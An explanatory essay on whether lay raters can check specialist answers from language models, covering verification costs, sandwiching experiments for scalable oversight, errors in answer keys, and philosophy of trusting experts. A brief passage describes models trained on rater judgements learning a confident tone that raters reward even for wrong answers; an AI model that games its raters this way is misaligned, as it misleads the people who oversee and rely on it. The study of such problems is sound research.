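# Whether lay raters can check specialist answers

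## What it means to check an answer

Companies that build AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people to judge what the models write. A rater typically sees a question with one or two answers, and gives a score or picks the better answer. Developers and outside researchers use these judgements to rank models, and developers also use them to train models to write more of what raters liked. Many of the questions concern medicine, law, programming or physics, so raters often judge answers they could not have written themselves.

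A lay rater is a person who judges an answer without training in its field. Many paid raters are generalists, who judge answers across many fields and may well hold a degree in one of them. A specialist has advanced training or professional practice in the field of the question. Whether someone is a lay rater or a specialist therefore depends on the question. A tax lawyer is a specialist on trusts but an out-of-field expert on kidney failure, with a professional's habits of mind and no medical knowledge.

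Cost largely determines who rates answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an overview of how engineers build and test such systems, treats specialists as indispensable for checking medical advice or harmful outputs. For large collections of preference data (records of which of two answers a rater chose), it describes crowdsourcing with strict quality control as often the only feasible option. Crowdsourcing means hiring many people for small tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. The overview recommends crowdworkers for judging simple preferences and fluency, and specialists for judging technical accuracy. That division is hard to maintain because choosing between two answers to a medical question partly involves judging their technical accuracy, even when the rater isn't equipped to do so.

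### Four rating tasks

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" A rater who produces an answer has to come up with "Canberra" unaided. A rater who chooses among options sees Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra and Perth, and knows that one of them is right. A rater who judges correctness sees a single answer, such as "Sydney", and has to accept or reject it. A rater who states a preference reads two answers, perhaps a paragraph each on the city and its history, and says which is better. Neither paragraph has to be correct, and the rater might reasonably prefer a detailed, readable paragraph with one wrong date to a sparse one without errors.

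Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, work out how producing, choosing and judging answers are related. Let *S* be the set of all possible answers to a question and *A* the set of correct ones. Producing means naming a member of *A*, judging means deciding whether any given answer belongs to *A*, and choosing means picking the member of *A* from a short list that contains exactly one. Anyone who can judge can therefore choose, by judging each option in turn. Someone who can choose can't necessarily judge, because choosing relies on the guarantee that one option is correct, and a single answer presented alone comes with no such guarantee. If a question has exactly one correct answer, anyone who can produce it can also judge other answers by comparing them with it. This comparison isn't enough when there are many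 correct answers, so a student who can write one valid proof may be unable to judge a different one. Producing a correct answer gets easier as *A* grows. Someone who guesses at random and can test each guess needs |*S*|/|*A*| guesses on average.

An experiment from the same paper shows how much easier choosing can be. Chandak and colleagues trained a small language model to pick the right option without showing it the question. It was right 83% of the time on TruthfulQA v2, a two-option test built around common misconceptions, and 41% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-option exam-style questions where blind guessing gives 10%. The wrong options evidently looked different from the right ones. A human rater who does well on multiple choice may have picked up some of the same cues.

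How closely preference follows correctness has to be measured. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) includes a small test. Raters compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of the pairs equally good. In the other 57, their preference agreed with an automated correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%), compared with the 50% expected by chance. Another language model produced the correctness scores, so some of the 16 disagreements may be its mistakes rather than the raters'. But the raters had the relevant source text, which lay raters often do not. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of legal work, 51 lawyers graded model-written documents against a list of criteria and, as a separate task, said which document in each pair they preferred.

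### Direct and indirect checks

In a direct check, the rater tests the answer itself by looking it up, recomputing it or following the argument. In an indirect check, the rater judges the source of the answer by its credentials, track record, agreement with other sources, and manner. Suppose a rater is checking a model's answer about how much of a painkiller a 20-kilogram child may have. Finding the dose per kilogram in a reference book on medicines and multiplying it by 20 is a direct check. Asking the model the same question three times and getting the same figure each time is an indirect check, and so is noticing that the answer reads as if a pharmacist had written it.

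Direct and indirect checks overlap somewhat. A rater who looks up a dose trusts the reference book, presumably because of who publishes it, so most direct checks depend on an indirect one at some point. Still, the rater has compared the content of the answer with a source other than the model.

Indirect checks are attractive because anyone can make them. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, imagine people without medical training who try to get sound medical advice from a model by accepting only claims that it makes consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. They warn that this may not work. Models learn a good deal of outdated and debunked medicine as well as sound medicine, and they can repeat a popular error consistently. The manner of an answer is probably an even worse guide to its accuracy. Irving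 and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, point out that a system trained on human data might have no notion of truth apart from which answers people call best. If raters reward a confident tone, such a system will learn to use it, even for wrong answers.

### When checking is easier than producing

People usually expect lay raters to manage a direct check because checking an answer can take far less work than finding it. For example, someone asked for two whole numbers larger than 1 that multiply to 8,051 must, without a trick, try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes. Twenty-two primes fail before 83 works. Someone given the answer, 83 and 97, can check it with a single multiplication. With numbers hundreds of digits long, the search becomes hopeless while the check stays quick. Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that the security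 of the internet depends on this difference.

The claim that 8,053 has no factors apart from 1 and itself is true, but a rater cannot check it by multiplying. Unless the answer comes with a proof, a rater working by hand has to try every prime up to 89, as the person who made the claim did. So the ease of checking depends on the kind of answer. One example is enough to confirm that something exists, but to confirm that nothing is wrong or missing, the checker has to repeat the whole search. People often ask specialists for answers of this second kind, such as "these two drugs do not interact" or "this contract has no loophole."

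Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples that range from easy to hard to check. A finished sudoku takes moments to check and much longer to solve. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers is about as much work as adding them. An essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a second to propose but would take years to test. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, checking the final answer to a competition problem becomes trivial. Chandak and colleagues measured this effect on competition mathematics with Scott's π, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when two graders always agree. The language model DeepSeek v3 reached 0.72 against the true grades when it judged answers unaided, and 0.98 when it had the key.

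Researchers have also used language models to test whether checking an answer is easier than producing one, though the results apply to people only by analogy. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports that three models, checking their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems step by step, judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had got right. Exceeding that share is easier than it looks, because a model that approved every step would agree with the human graders on every step it had got right and so would already match it. Chandak and colleagues used a stricter count, in which a model earned credit only if it accepted the right option and rejected every wrong one, and found judging and producing close in difficulty.

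Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three reasons why checking an answer may be easier than producing one, each for a different kind of answer. With facts, people can pick a name from a list that they could not have recalled. With computations such as factoring 8,051, the checker does not have to search for the factors. With art, people can recognise the quality of Shakespeare's prose without being able to imitate it or say what makes it good. Recognising facts can be easy partly because people or models may accept wrong answers along with right ones. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave only the new answer to open questions but also accepted the old one if someone proposed it. For art, there is no objective measure of how well someone recognises quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that when the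 only check is an approximate sense of quality, using it to pick answers raises their expected quality but guarantees nothing about any particular answer.

### Three gaps that look like a lack of expertise

A rater may pass a wrong answer for at least three reasons, all of which can look like a lack of expertise. The rater may not have seen the source, such as a novel or a set of company accounts that the model has read. The rater may have the accounts but only five minutes to read them. Or the rater may lack the training to see that an entry is improper, even after a week with the accounts. Only the lack of training is a specialist gap. One way to identify it is to imagine giving the rater the source and a free day. That would be enough for a rater who lacked only the source or the time, but an untrained rater would still need years of study.

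Experimenters nonetheless often withhold a source from raters or limit their time, and use the resulting gap as a substitute for a gap in training. Bowman and colleagues tested raters on one task with a training gap and one with a time gap. The first used questions from MMLU, a benchmark drawn largely from practice exams up to professional level, which often require specialised knowledge. The second used QuALITY, a reading test on stories of about 5,000 words. Raters had five minutes with stories that ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read, a gap that any college-educated person fluent in English could close by reading on.

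Experimenters use an unread text in place of missing expertise because anyone allowed to read the text can then supply reliable correct answers, so there is no need to hire a cardiologist. But the result is weaker evidence about whether lay raters can check answers in cardiology. Help that gets a rater through a long story in five minutes saves reading time, but it may do nothing for a rater who has read a whole diagnosis and cannot tell whether it follows from the symptoms.

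An answer key can similarly hide a gap in training. To grade answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, two members of Chandak's team spent about five minutes on each question and its four model answers. They could work across the sciences at this pace because a specialist had already worked out the correct answers, and they only had to judge whether each model answer was equivalent. A lay rater checking the answer to a new question has no answer key to compare it with.

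Irving and Askell gave four reasons why people might answer wrongly when asked directly whether a statement or an action is good. First, people have cognitive and ethical biases, such as favouring their own group, and they tend to answer direct questions quickly and intuitively. Second, they may lack knowledge of the field. Judging whether an injury amounts to malpractice can take detailed knowledge of medicine and law, and some questions need more fields than any one person commands. Third, their capacity for thought is limited, so nobody can work out the best move in a hard chess position, or the best transit system for a city, in the time available. Fourth, the correct answer may vary between communities. In a trust game, where one player hands money to another and hopes to get some back, the right amount to return depends on what the community expects.

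On this list, lack of knowledge is the training gap, and limited capacity is similar to the time gap. But specialist training is not a general cure for bias, and where the correct answer depends on the community, a specialist from elsewhere may do worse than an untrained member. Irving and Askell still held that a right answer exists in all these cases, roughly the one a person would give with their biases pointed out, access to all the world's knowledge, and unlimited time to think. This ideal is coherent, but no experimenter can consult such a person. In practice, the answer key comes from specialists, who have some of the same limits.

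### Supervising a model that knows more

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people supervise models that know or can do more than they can. A judge may be able to follow an argument that he or she could never have devised, and Irving and Askell hoped that such methods could build on this. The methods are hard to test, because if nobody can tell whether the model is right, nobody can tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way round this called sandwiching. As Bowman and colleagues, who ran the first such experiment, describe it, the model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. The less able group understands the task and means well but lacks some knowledge or skill that it demands. These people try to get reliable work out of the model without consulting experts or expert writings. The experts take no part until the end, when they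 score how well the others did. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) uses the same arrangement for software, with a user who cannot fully specify or check what he or she wants, a model that writes the requirements for the program, and an expert evaluator. Bowman and colleagues used an existing answer key in place of the experts. Both versions need a task on which somebody still knows better than the model.

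## Three everyday questions: a film plot, two areas and a novel

Sandwiching works only if the answer key is right. Lay people have to trust the key when the questions are medical, so it helps to start with three questions whose answers anyone can check: how many people the shark kills in *Jaws*, which of two triangles is larger, and who the villain of *Wuthering Heights* is. A lay rater could start checking an answer to any of these without specialist training, but could still make mistakes at several points.

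### How many people does the shark kill?

*Jaws* (1975) is Steven Spielberg's film about a shark that attacks swimmers off Amity, a seaside town. The question about it came from a proposed bet. In 2022 Elon Musk tweeted that he expected to see artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities, in 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, offered to bet $100,000 against it, and others raised his stake to $500,000. Marcus set five tests, of which an AI would have to pass three. One test consisted of questions about a film, and another of questions about a novel. Musk had not replied when William Benzon, who trained as a literary critic, wrote some sample questions on *Jaws*, with his own answers and comments on how strictly to mark them.

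Benzon counts five deaths in *Jaws*. The shark kills a young woman on a night swim in the opening scene, a boy off a crowded beach, a fisherman, a man in a daylight attack, and finally Quint, the shark hunter the town hired. The cast list on TMDB, a film database that its users edit, lists the first four as Chrissie, Alex Kintner, Ben Gardner and "Estuary Victim".

1. Get hold of the film. It lasts 124 minutes, according to Festival de Cannes, and a rater with a few minutes for each answer will fall back on memory or a plot summary. Benzon has found mistakes about plain events both in professional reviews, which critics once had to write after a single viewing, and in Wikipedia's summaries.
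2. Decide which deaths the question covers. Quint tells of spending days in the water after his navy ship sank, while sharks killed the men around him. Those were other sharks, decades earlier.
3. Count. The camera never shows the fisherman's death. The audience infers it when two characters, out at night looking for the shark, come across his wrecked boat and his body. Benzon had to go back and verify this death when he wrote about the film.
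4. Compare the count with the model's answer. "Five" matches. An answer that describes everyone except the fisherman falls one short, but Benzon would accept it as long as it named Quint.

Memory of a film is a poor check on a model's summary because the model's mistakes can closely resemble what a viewer half remembers. Mike Caulfield, in *Rewinder*, examines a model's summary of *Working Girl*, a comedy about a secretary, Tess, who passes herself off as an executive. In the summary, Tess impersonates her boss and discovers a written proposal while minding the office, but in the film she keeps her own name and finds voice memos while housesitting. Caulfield says that anyone who had just watched the film would notice every error, and that the plot would not work if the errors were true. Someone who saw it years ago would probably think the summary was good. He suspects that genre is part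 of the reason, because people in films more often find documents, and find them at the office, so the wrong version sounds more typical than the right one.

A rater without the film might rely on Benzon's key instead, but the key also has errors. It lists the men on the *Orca*, the boat that goes after the shark, as Quint, Sheriff Brody and a shark expert called Cooper. The film has no Cooper; the classic-film channel TCM, TMDB and Festival de Cannes all credit Richard Dreyfuss as Hooper. Benzon writes "Cooper" every time, so this looks like a misremembered name rather than a typo. A rater who trusted the key would mark "Hooper" as an error and, given two answers that differed only in this name, prefer the one with "Cooper". Training on that choice would push a model towards the wrong name.

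In another question, Benzon mistakenly calls Brody a native of Amity and asks what significance this has in the film. TCM describes Brody as a New Yorker, and Benzon himself comments that Brody's wife is keenly aware that she and Brody are outsiders, so Benzon presumably meant to write "not a native". A model that corrected the premise would be right, but a rater who held it to the question's wording might well mark it down for failing to answer.

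The credits settle Hooper's name, but it helps to check more than one list. Festival de Cannes lists Anthony Hamilton as the actor who plays the mayor, while TCM and TMDB correctly list Murray Hamilton. If the question had been about that actor, a rater who checked only the festival's official page would have got it wrong, despite using a more respectable source than Benzon's key.

Researchers' answer keys contain similar faults. In *LiteraryQA*, Bonomo, Gioffré and Navigli (2025) tried to repair NarrativeQA, a widely used set of questions about books and film scripts. Its question writers had worked from plot summaries instead of the full stories, and for 8 of the 177 books in the test set, the summary did not match the text. Bonomo and colleagues looked for faults such as misspelled character names, false assumptions in the questions, and inaccurate or incomplete answers. They had a language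 model correct the question-answer pairs for 138 literary works, and it changed 1,608 of 4,223 pairs, or 38%. Fewer pairs than that were faulty, because many changes only reworded acceptable text.

Two members of the team also checked 583 of the pairs by hand, which took each of them about 30 hours, or three minutes a pair. They still sometimes disagreed about whether an original question or answer was acceptable. Their Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance much as Scott's π does, ranged from 0.68 to 0.75.

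Benzon's remedy was to agree on the answers before the contest. A panel of three to five experts would choose the film, write the questions (he suggests about 20) and work out the range of acceptable answers to each. They might also show the film to a sample of people and ask them the same questions, so the judge would know how humans answer. The judge would get all this in writing beforehand, and the teams entering AI systems would not see the questions.

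Benzon would allow an AI more latitude on some questions than on others. The mayor is reluctant to close the beaches because the town depends on its summer visitors, and Benzon thinks an AI must get this almost exactly right, since the film says so in nearly those words. An answer about why each man joined the hunt could leave something out. "Two" is the correct number of sharks killed, but it is not enough, because he wants the answer to distinguish the killer shark from the one that people mistook for it.

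A second reader would probably have caught "Cooper". An agreed range would also settle how to mark an answer that leaves out the fisherman, which two careful raters could otherwise mark differently after watching the same film. Benzon didn't think a panel could foresee everything, because he expected the questioning to turn into open-ended conversation.

Marcus later made a similar bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Marcus's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms, which keep the film task and leave the verdict to judges. The AI must not have seen the film before and may not read reviews, so it can't repeat other people's answers. But if the film is new, the judges will have few published accounts to check the AI's answers against, and will have to watch it closely themselves.

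### Which triangle is larger, and which country?

One triangle has sides of 5, 5 and 6, and another has sides of 5, 5 and 8. Many people asked which has the larger area would guess the one with the longer side. To check, a rater can take the unequal side of each triangle as the base and draw a line from the opposite corner to its midpoint. This cuts the triangle into two right-angled halves, and Pythagoras's theorem gives the height.

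For the triangle with base 6, half the base is 3, so the height is √(5² − 3²) = √16 = 4 and the area is ½ × 6 × 4 = 12. For the triangle with base 8, half the base is 4, so the height is √(5² − 4²) = √9 = 3 and the area is ½ × 8 × 3 = 12. The areas are equal because each triangle is made of two right triangles with sides 3, 4 and 5, joined along the side of length 4 in the first and the side of length 3 in the second.

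The guess fails because lengthening the base also reduces the triangle's height. With two sides of 5 and a base of length *b*, the area is (*b*/2) × √(25 − *b*²/4). The area rises to a maximum of 12.5 when *b* is about 7.07, then falls to zero at *b* = 10, when the two equal sides lie flat along the base. The bases 6 and 8 are on either side of this maximum, and both give an area of 12.

A rater can still get the check wrong. The most likely mistake is to multiply the base by the sloping side instead of the height, which gives areas of 15 and 20 and seems to confirm the guess. Repeating the same method would repeat the mistake, so a different method is a better safeguard. Heron's formula needs only the lengths of the sides. If *s* is half the perimeter, the square of the area is *s* times the product of *s* minus each side. That gives 8 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 144 for one triangle and 9 × 4 × 4 × 1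 = 144 for the other, so both areas are 12. The rater can look the formula up, and the arithmetic takes a minute or two, far less than following a long proof.

The question's wording can also mislead, because "which is larger" implies that one triangle is larger. If one model answer picks the triangle with base 6 and the other picks the one with base 8, both are wrong, since the areas are equal. A rater who only has to state a preference can choose between the answers without noticing the error.

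A rater who wants to know whether Greenland is larger than the Democratic Republic of the Congo has to look it up, and may use a world map. On a map in the Mercator projection, which many wall maps and online maps use, Greenland appears several times larger. The projection stretches lengths at latitude φ by a factor of 1/cos φ in every direction, so it stretches areas by 1/cos² φ. The Congo lies across the equator, where the factor is close to 1. At 72° north, roughly the middle of Greenland, cos φ is about 0.31, so the map enlarges areas there more than ten times.

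By official figures, Greenland covers about 2.17 million square kilometres and the Congo about 2.34 million, which makes the Congo about 8% larger. Greenland's figure includes the ice sheet that covers about four-fifths of the island, so leaving out the ice would widen the gap. A rater who consulted the map tried to check the answer directly, but would probably be more confident of the wrong answer than someone who had guessed.

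Official figures can put either the United States or China ahead, depending on which area is measured. The United States covers about 9.83 million square kilometres including its coastal and territorial waters, and about 9.53 million counting only land, inland waters and its share of the Great Lakes. The usual figure for China, about 9.6 million, falls between the two. It does not appear to include China's coastal sea, so the comparison that puts the United States ahead is probably not like for like. On land area alone, China is again ahead, with about 9.33 million against 9.15 million. The definition of area therefore has to be settled before the countries are compared. Otherwise, a rater who finds one genuine figure may reject an answer based on another.

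### Why Lockwood misreads the household

Emily Brontë's *Wuthering Heights* (1847) follows two families on the Yorkshire moors, the Earnshaws of Wuthering Heights and the Lintons of Thrushcross Grange. It also follows Heathcliff, a foundling whom the Earnshaws take in. Lockwood, a newcomer who rents the Grange from Heathcliff, narrates the book, but he hears most of the story from Nelly Dean, a servant who has worked for both families. Benzon suggested it for the test on a novel because the order of events is hard to reconstruct. The book opens near the end of the story and then goes back about thirty years.

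He also proposed asking why Lockwood gets the people at the Heights wrong. In the second chapter Lockwood finds Heathcliff, who is about forty, with a girl who looks under seventeen and a rough young man. He takes the girl for Heathcliff's wife. When Heathcliff scoffs at this, Lockwood notices the difference in age and decides that the young man must be Heathcliff's son and the girl's husband. *The Strangeness of Wuthering Heights* (Krupat, 1970) quotes the passage in which he pities her because "she has thrown herself away upon that boor". She is actually the widow of Heathcliff's son, and the young man is Hareton Earnshaw, who is not Heathcliff's son.

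To check an answer about this, a rater has to find the scene, separate what Lockwood supposes from what is true, and read on until the others correct him. A rater who stopped a page early would confirm a marriage that never took place, since Lockwood reports his guesses with some assurance. Benzon's own answer is that a visitor who finds men and women of two generations in one house assumes they are a married couple and their children. That is roughly right, because Lockwood does assume they are a family, but it doesn't quite match either of his guesses.

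Benzon's plot summary also says that Lockwood falls ill and returns to the Heights, where Nelly nurses him. In the novel she nurses him at the Grange, where she is housekeeper when the book begins, as The Reader's Guide to Wuthering Heights' *Ellen “Nelly” Dean* confirms. Benzon had read the book three or four times and was arguing that even its surface events are easy to get wrong. The mistake rather supports him, and anyone with a copy of the novel can correct it.

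### Whether Nelly Dean is the villain

In "The Villain in Wuthering Heights", published in *Nineteenth-Century Fiction* in 1958, James Hafley argued that the novel's villain is Nelly Dean, and called her "one of the consummate villains in English literature". Many readers would think a model that gave this answer had made a plain mistake, because Heathcliff, who spends much of the book taking revenge on both families, is the obvious candidate.

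Przybylowicz (2013), in *(Dys)Function in the Moors*, mentions two of the scenes Hafley relied on. On Heathcliff's first night with the Earnshaws, when he is a small child, Nelly leaves him on the stair landing and hopes he will be gone in the morning. Years later, she lets him overhear Catherine Earnshaw say it would degrade her to marry him. He slips out before Catherine says how much she loves him and stays away for three years, during which she marries Edgar Linton.

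A rater with the novel can find both scenes. It is much harder to tell from the text what Nelly intended, because she is telling the story. She says she thought Heathcliff had gone out to the barn and noticed him only as he got up to leave. If she is honest, the damage was largely accidental, but the schemer Hafley describes would say the same thing. Przybylowicz points out that a villainous Nelly would probably leave important facts out of her story. Much of the evidence in her defence therefore comes from Nelly herself, so rereading the novel does not give a rater an independent check on it.

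Other critics disagree about how far Hafley is right. *Infanticide and Sadism in Wuthering Heights* (1963) calls his argument, in which Heathcliff is a kind of Othello who never sees through Nelly's treachery, "absurdly overstated" in a note, but credits him with showing how ruthless her stratagems are. The note likens her to a corporal who manipulates officers to win promotion. Ikeler, in *The Case Against Nelly Dean*, goes further and sees her as a "premeditating villain" in the first half of the novel, while acknowledging that critics usually stress her practical good sense. Przybylowicz thinks that every character in the book is a villain of some kind, and that Nelly's narration makes Heathcliff look worse than the rest.

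Krupat describes a similar division. In 1850 Charlotte Brontë, Emily's sister, praised Nelly's benevolence and fidelity, and in 1958 the critic Mary Visick called her "a sane narrator". Krupat reports that another critic, John Mathison, ultimately found her the villain, but also quotes him calling her "an admirable woman". A rater who relied on Krupat's survey could therefore place Mathison on either side. Krupat doubts that readers can simply accept or reject Nelly's view, because they learn of most events only through her and Lockwood.

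A lay rater is unlikely to know any of this and would probably turn to a study guide. SparkNotes' *Nelly Dean* describes a patient, responsible and resourceful woman who cares for other people's children, though it adds that she sometimes interferes too much. The Reader's Guide to Wuthering Heights calls her intelligent and compassionate. Because the two sources agree and neither mentions Hafley, the rater would have good reason to mark the model's answer as an error, even though scholars have published and debated that reading for decades. A rater who came across the title of Hafley's article might make the opposite mistake and accept the disputed claim that Nelly is the villain as an established fact.

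A rater could check parts of the model's answer by looking in a library catalogue to see whether Hafley published such an argument, and in the novel to see whether the scenes occur. Whether the scenes make Nelly a villain is a judgement, and Benzon's panel could at most agree on which readings a competent critic might defend. Hafley's would presumably be among them even if nobody on the panel believed it. The panel would also have to distinguish an answer that presents his view as one position in a dispute from one that states it as fact. Lay and trained readers also disagree about the quality of poems and stories, and they can't settle that by pointing to a passage either.

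A careful lay rater with the film, the novel, a table of official areas and a free day could correct nearly every mistake described here, including those in Benzon's key. The triangles would need only a short computation. A day in a library would be enough to find Hafley and his critics on Nelly. But judging how well his argument stands up against theirs takes wider knowledge of what critics have said about the novel and its narrators, and a rater without it might not think to look for the argument at all.

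## How a layperson can judge between two experts

A rater who has found Hafley's article and his critics' replies knows that trained readers disagree about Nelly Dean, but still has to decide whom to believe. Patients whose doctors disagree on a diagnosis and jurors who hear an expert witness from each side are in the same position. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates asks whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender.

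Suppose a homeowner finds a crack in a wall and calls two structural engineers. One says the foundations are still sinking, and the other says the house stopped moving years ago. Both cite readings that the homeowner can't interpret, and the homeowner has to decide whether to pay for repairs without first training as an engineer.

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig stressed that a layperson lacks the expert's reasons, and he regarded the layperson's trust as blind, though he thought people could still gain knowledge this way. In "Experts" (2001), Goldman objected that blind trust would give a layperson no rational grounds for preferring one expert to another. For example, a homeowner who can't follow an engineer's reasons for thinking that the foundations are sinking may still have separate reasons for thinking that this engineer's case is better than a rival's,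 such as that the engineer was right about three other houses in the street. Goldman claimed that Hardwig had paid such reasons too little attention, not that they are always available or easy to get.

### Five sources of evidence

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the experts' field and a novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. For the homeowner, "this clay shrinks in dry summers" is esoteric. Statements the novice can assess, such as "the crack is wider than it was in March", are exoteric. Experts argue largely from esoteric statements, so a novice can seldom check their conclusions directly. Goldman examines five other sources of evidence: the arguments as the experts present them, agreement from other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records.

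To be convinced by an engineer's argument itself, the homeowner would have to know that its premises are true and that they support the conclusion, and the other engineer may dispute both. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something from how the exchange goes. If one engineer rebuts every point the other makes, and the other rebuts nothing, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He considers quick, smooth replies a much weaker sign, because a well-coached witness can give them. He also cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warned that demeanour is especially untrustworthy where people pay well for it, as they do in trials.

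A novice who counts rebuttals can't tell a good one from an empty one, so an expert who always has something to say will seem to win. This is a problem for debate, a training method in which models argue before a judge, because language models can produce a reply to almost anything.

Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because they show that established engineers were satisfied with someone's grasp of the field's methods and accepted facts. They help the homeowner exclude an impostor, but not choose between two licensed engineers. They are also only as reliable as the field's own expertise. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes's 1994 critique of the mental health profession, where credentials are plentiful but real expertise is, on Dawes's evidence, very much in doubt.

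An expert's interests are often easier to discover. If one engineer works for the insurer that would pay for the repairs, the homeowner has a reason to trust the other more. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Part of this difference may be because companies sponsored more promising drugs. Still, a reader can find out who paid without any training in oncology. A bias that a whole profession shares is much harder for an outsider to see, and consulting a third member won't reveal it.

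Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence, but a novice would seem to need the right answers to score an expert's past ones. He answers that novices can sometimes check later a statement that only experts could judge when it was made. He imagines someone in 2000 predicting a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people in 2000 could only guess whether this was true, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that the person has some special knowledge or method, even if they don't understand it. The homeowner could likewise fix a gauge across the crack and see in a year which engineer was right.

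An expert's track record is stronger evidence when it would be hard to match by luck. Someone who guesses at ten yes-or-no questions has a 17% chance of getting at least seven right, while an expert who is right 70% of the time has a 35% chance of getting fewer than seven, so ten answers are too few to distinguish them reliably. An eclipse forecast that names the day and the city is far harder to get right by luck. But a good record on eclipses is little evidence that the same astronomer is right about the origin of the universe, and a homeowner may have to decide on repairs before there is time to collect a long enough record.

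### How much agreement is worth

A layperson can try to settle a disagreement between two experts by asking more experts. American courts took a similar approach from 1923 to 1993, when the governing test for scientific testimony was whether the principle behind it had gained general acceptance in its field. Whether such agreement is good evidence depends largely on how the experts came to agree.

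Suppose a homeowner with no initial leaning asks two engineers a yes-or-no question, and each engineer is right 70% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no. If the engineers work independently, both are right in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and both are wrong in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. They agree in 58% of cases, so when they agree, they are right 0.49/0.58, or about 84%, of the time. If the second engineer copies the first, they always agree but are still right only 70% of the time, because the second answer adds no evidence.

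Goldman made the point with Bayes' rule, a formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. The effect of the second expert's agreement depends on how likely it is when the first expert is right, compared with when the first is wrong. For an independent engineer, that ratio is 0.7 to 0.3. For a copyist it is 1 to 1, so agreement shouldn't change the belief. The ratio is also 1 to 1 for an engineer who agrees with the first 80% of the time whether or not the first is right, so occasional dissent doesn't prove independence. If the second engineer copies half the time and otherwise works alone, the ratio is 0.85 to 0.65, and agreement raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to about 75%.

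A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. If ten engineers copy one leader and two others independently reach the opposite answer, the two are right 70% of the time, given the same individual accuracy. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people should assume experts' opinions are independent unless they have evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field often learn from the same teachers and authorities even if they have never met. The same caution applies to two language models that learned from much the same text.

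In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea. But he argues that Goldman's principle, that an opinion adds no weight if it is not independent of the others, is not true in general. He holds that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unconvincing, including his main one, a guru whose followers believe whatever he says.

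A follower's opinion might count if the follower is good at choosing whom to follow. If two equally reliable engineers disagree, each has an even chance of being right. Suppose a neighbour knows nothing about foundations but can pick the right engineer 60% of the time, perhaps from having watched both at work. The neighbour's support then raises that engineer's chance of being right to 60%, even though the neighbour's opinion about the foundations is entirely borrowed. This is consistent with Goldman's arithmetic, since the neighbour is more likely to side with an engineer who is right than with one who is wrong. A novice therefore has to ask how a crowd of followers chose their leader before dismissing them.

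The calculation also assumes that experts do better than chance. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi disputes this for judgements made under uncertainty. He cites evidence that such expert judgements are not significantly more likely to be true than those of novices, or even than chance, and that experts are vulnerable to similar cognitive biases. If two independent experts are each right only 40% of the time, because the question misleads most experts, they are right 31% of the time when they agree. Mizrahi's challenge can't apply to every field, since astronomers predict eclipses. But it means that someone has to measure experts' accuracy on the kind of question at issue before a novice can rely much on their agreement.

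### Fields that offer outsiders no test

Such measurement requires answers that somebody other than the experts can check. Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2018) considers fields that may have no such answers. He calls a field obvious if an average adult can recognise its successes. A driver with no mechanical training can tell when a mechanic has fixed a car that would not start. Passengers can't judge an aeronautical engineer's calculations, but they know that planes rarely crash. That gives them reason to trust the whole discipline, and therefore the licences it awards.

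A subtle field has no test of expertise that outsiders can apply. Nguyen says he can't tell a good proof in number theory from mechanically generated garbage. But an outsider may be able to trust a subtle field through its links to an obvious one. Nuclear engineers rely on particle physics, and anyone can see whether a reactor works, so a working reactor gives outsiders some reason to trust the physicists. Nguyen calls a subtle field without such links a cognitive island. He thinks the likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics.

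On a cognitive island, a complete novice can't identify the experts, let alone choose between them. The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that this makes expert moral advice useless, because the only people who need it can't find it. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice already know something about the subject. Trained musicians, for example, ask one another which albums to buy. Someone with partial knowledge can even recognise an adviser who knows more than they do, for instance when the adviser keeps raising arguments that they find, on reflection, to be better than their own.

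This method works only for people whose judgement is already reasonably sound. Someone with badly mistaken views will find bad advisers persuasive, and the advisers' agreement will then strengthen the mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith. For him, one sign of a friend's superior understanding is that they can explain your own intuitions better than you can. A language model's answer might well do the same for a rater, and it would feel no different if the rater's intuitions were wrong.

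Nguyen suspects that literary theory is subtle, which would put it in the same category as number theory. The two differ more in their links to other fields. Cryptography uses number theory to protect online payments, and customers eventually notice if the protection fails. Nothing comparable depends on whether Hafley is right that Nelly Dean is a villain.

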